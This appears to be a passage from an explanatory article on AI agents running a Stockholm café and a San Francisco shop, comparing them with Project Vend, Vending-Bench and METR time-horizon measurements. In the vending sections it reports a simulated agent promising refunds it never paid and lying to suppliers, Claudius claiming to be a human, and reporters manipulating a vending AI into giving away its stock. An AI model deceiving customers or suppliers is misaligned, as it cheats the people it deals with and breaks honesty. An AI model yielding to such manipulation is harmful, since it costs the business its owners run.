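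By early May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, although much of the spending was on one-off setup costs. Business then got worse. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

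One reason may be that Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether in the summer, after noticing that the café was throwing away unsold pastries. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a Vietnamese report on the café in November, describes an empty food display. The only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper. Rubel Ali, a barista, said that groups of office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

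Some waste is normal in a profitable café. Suppose a pastry costs the café $c$ and sells for $p$, and an unsold one is worthless by evening. Ordering one more pastry raises the expected profit whenever

$$P(\text{it sells}) > \frac{c}{p}$$

If a pastry costs 10 kronor and sells for 40, the café should keep adding to its order until the chance of selling the next one falls to a quarter, which means it will have leftovers on most days. If it orders 20 pastries and sells 14, it takes in 560 kronor, pays 200 and earns 360, even though it throws six away. If it orders none, it avoids waste but earns nothing from pastries, and it also loses the customers who would have bought coffee with them.

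Reducing waste was a sensible step towards a profit, but Mona pursued it at the expense of profit, much as it had done with the electricity contract. Because the café sold no pastries, it also had no pastry sales figures that could have shown the decision was a mistake. The baristas could see people walking out, and customers could give Mona their views through a phone on the wall, though Kenh14 reports that it just repeated the opening hours. Neither source of information changed Mona's orders.

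### Vending machines, real and simulated

Andon Labs had started with something easier, a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, it and Anthropic put a version of Claude called Claudius in charge of the machine. Claudius lost money, gave goods away, let employees talk it into steep discounts and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

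The Observer reports that in the next phase the two companies updated the system and added two agents to work with Claudius, one called Clothius to design merchandise and one called Seymour Cash to act as chief executive. The system became better at finding products, setting prices that left a margin and completing sales. The business eventually made a profit and expanded to Anthropic's offices in New York and London.

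Anthropic limited its claim of improvement to customers who act in good faith. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal manipulated another AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. A shopkeeper also needs to recognize when a customer is lying, and the profit made in Anthropic's offices is little evidence that the AI can do this.

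Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a benchmark in which a model runs a simulated vending machine. The model orders stock, sets prices and tries to finish with as much money as possible. Models do much better there than Luna and Mona have, largely because of the setting.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend | Shop and café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | A program generates them | Mostly office staff, who pass the machine anyway | The agent has to attract them |
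| Employees to manage | None | None | Two in each business |
| Premises | Part of the simulation | Anthropic's offices | A lease at market rent |
| After a bad decision | The tester can start again | The loss is real but small | The loss is real, and customers may not return |

The simulation leaves out the parts of the work where Luna and Mona did worst. Nobody in it arrives late or asks for BankID, and no family leaves because there is no food. The remaining work is mostly buying, pricing and bargaining by text, which suits a language model well, much as chess suited AlphaZero.

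A high score in the simulation may also depend on conduct that would cause trouble outside it. The Associated Press reports that an agent in the vending simulation promised customers refunds it never paid, and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal. Petersson has said more ruthless models made more money in tests. In a real business, a supplier who discovers the lie can stop delivering, and a customer owed money can complain to the authorities.

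Anthropic attributed the early losses in Project Vend to its models trying too hard to be helpful and making decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This also fits Luna's patience with late employees. But it doesn't explain the eggs, and a harsher manner would not have staffed the shop on the three days it stayed closed.

### Hours of software work and months of trade

Language models now complete fairly long software tasks on their own. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reports this ability as a time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours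 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

The horizon measures the amount of human work in a task the model can finish successfully, so sixteen hours means two working days of a person's work. Luna has run a shop for months, but that doesn't give it a horizon of months, because any agent can keep running as long as someone pays for it.

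Most of Luna's work consists of tasks that would take a person well under a day, such as writing an advert, holding a 15-minute interview or ordering candles. Luna often did these competently. Many of its failures came from not connecting the tasks to each other, sometimes across months. For example, it wrote a good lateness policy, but the policy had no effect because Luna did not retrieve it when an employee sent a message weeks later.

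METR's software tasks test such connections less. A programmer's instructions usually state the goal, the relevant files are in one place, and a program can check the result. Feedback in a shop is slower and much less clear. If the shop makes only two sales in a day, the cause could be the price of the books, the smell of the candles or the rain. An agent could therefore have a very long time horizon on software tasks and still not know why a product isn't selling.

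### How much two businesses can prove

Some journalists doubt that the shop is a serious experiment. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except as marketing for Andon Labs. Andon Market's website advertises its appearance on the front page of the New York Times. Andon Labs also has a stake in the subject, since it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It decides which of Luna's records to publish, and mistakes such as an order for 120 eggs make better stories than correct orders, so the published incidents are a poor guide to how often things go wrong.

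However, the poor sales are more striking because the shop got national newspaper coverage in its first month, which few new gift shops do and which should have brought in customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report by SFGATE, which said in its headline that the shop had no customers. That report and the November accounts of the café matter because they don't depend only on what Andon Labs chose to tell.

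A more serious problem is that nobody gave a person the same money and premises for comparison. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs had signed a lease with a rent nearly twice the shop's eventual sales. A good human manager might have lost $39,000 too. The accounts therefore can't show whether Luna is worse than a person, or by how much. Adding the café's results doesn't solve this, because the café is in a different city and has a different model and budget.

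Some of the individual mistakes are clear without a comparison group, such as stocking eggs with no way to cook them or leaving the shop with no staff to open it. The successes are also informative without one. Luna turned a one-sentence goal into a painted, stocked and staffed shop, even though the shop went on to lose money.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is no longer a leading model, but problems continued after both agents were upgraded. Luna excused the 91-minute delay after its upgrade to Claude Fable 5, and Mona's food display was still empty in November, after the agent had moved to a newer OpenAI model. Each agent's notes and tools also matter. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning. Better memory might also fix forgotten orders and policies, though it would help less with the price of a book.

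Backlund hopes to keep Luna running for the full three years of the lease and to try new models as companies release them. That would allow a rough comparison between models in the same shop, but the results would be hard to interpret because each new model would take over its predecessor's stock, staff, notes and reputation, and might start at a busier time of year, such as just before Christmas.
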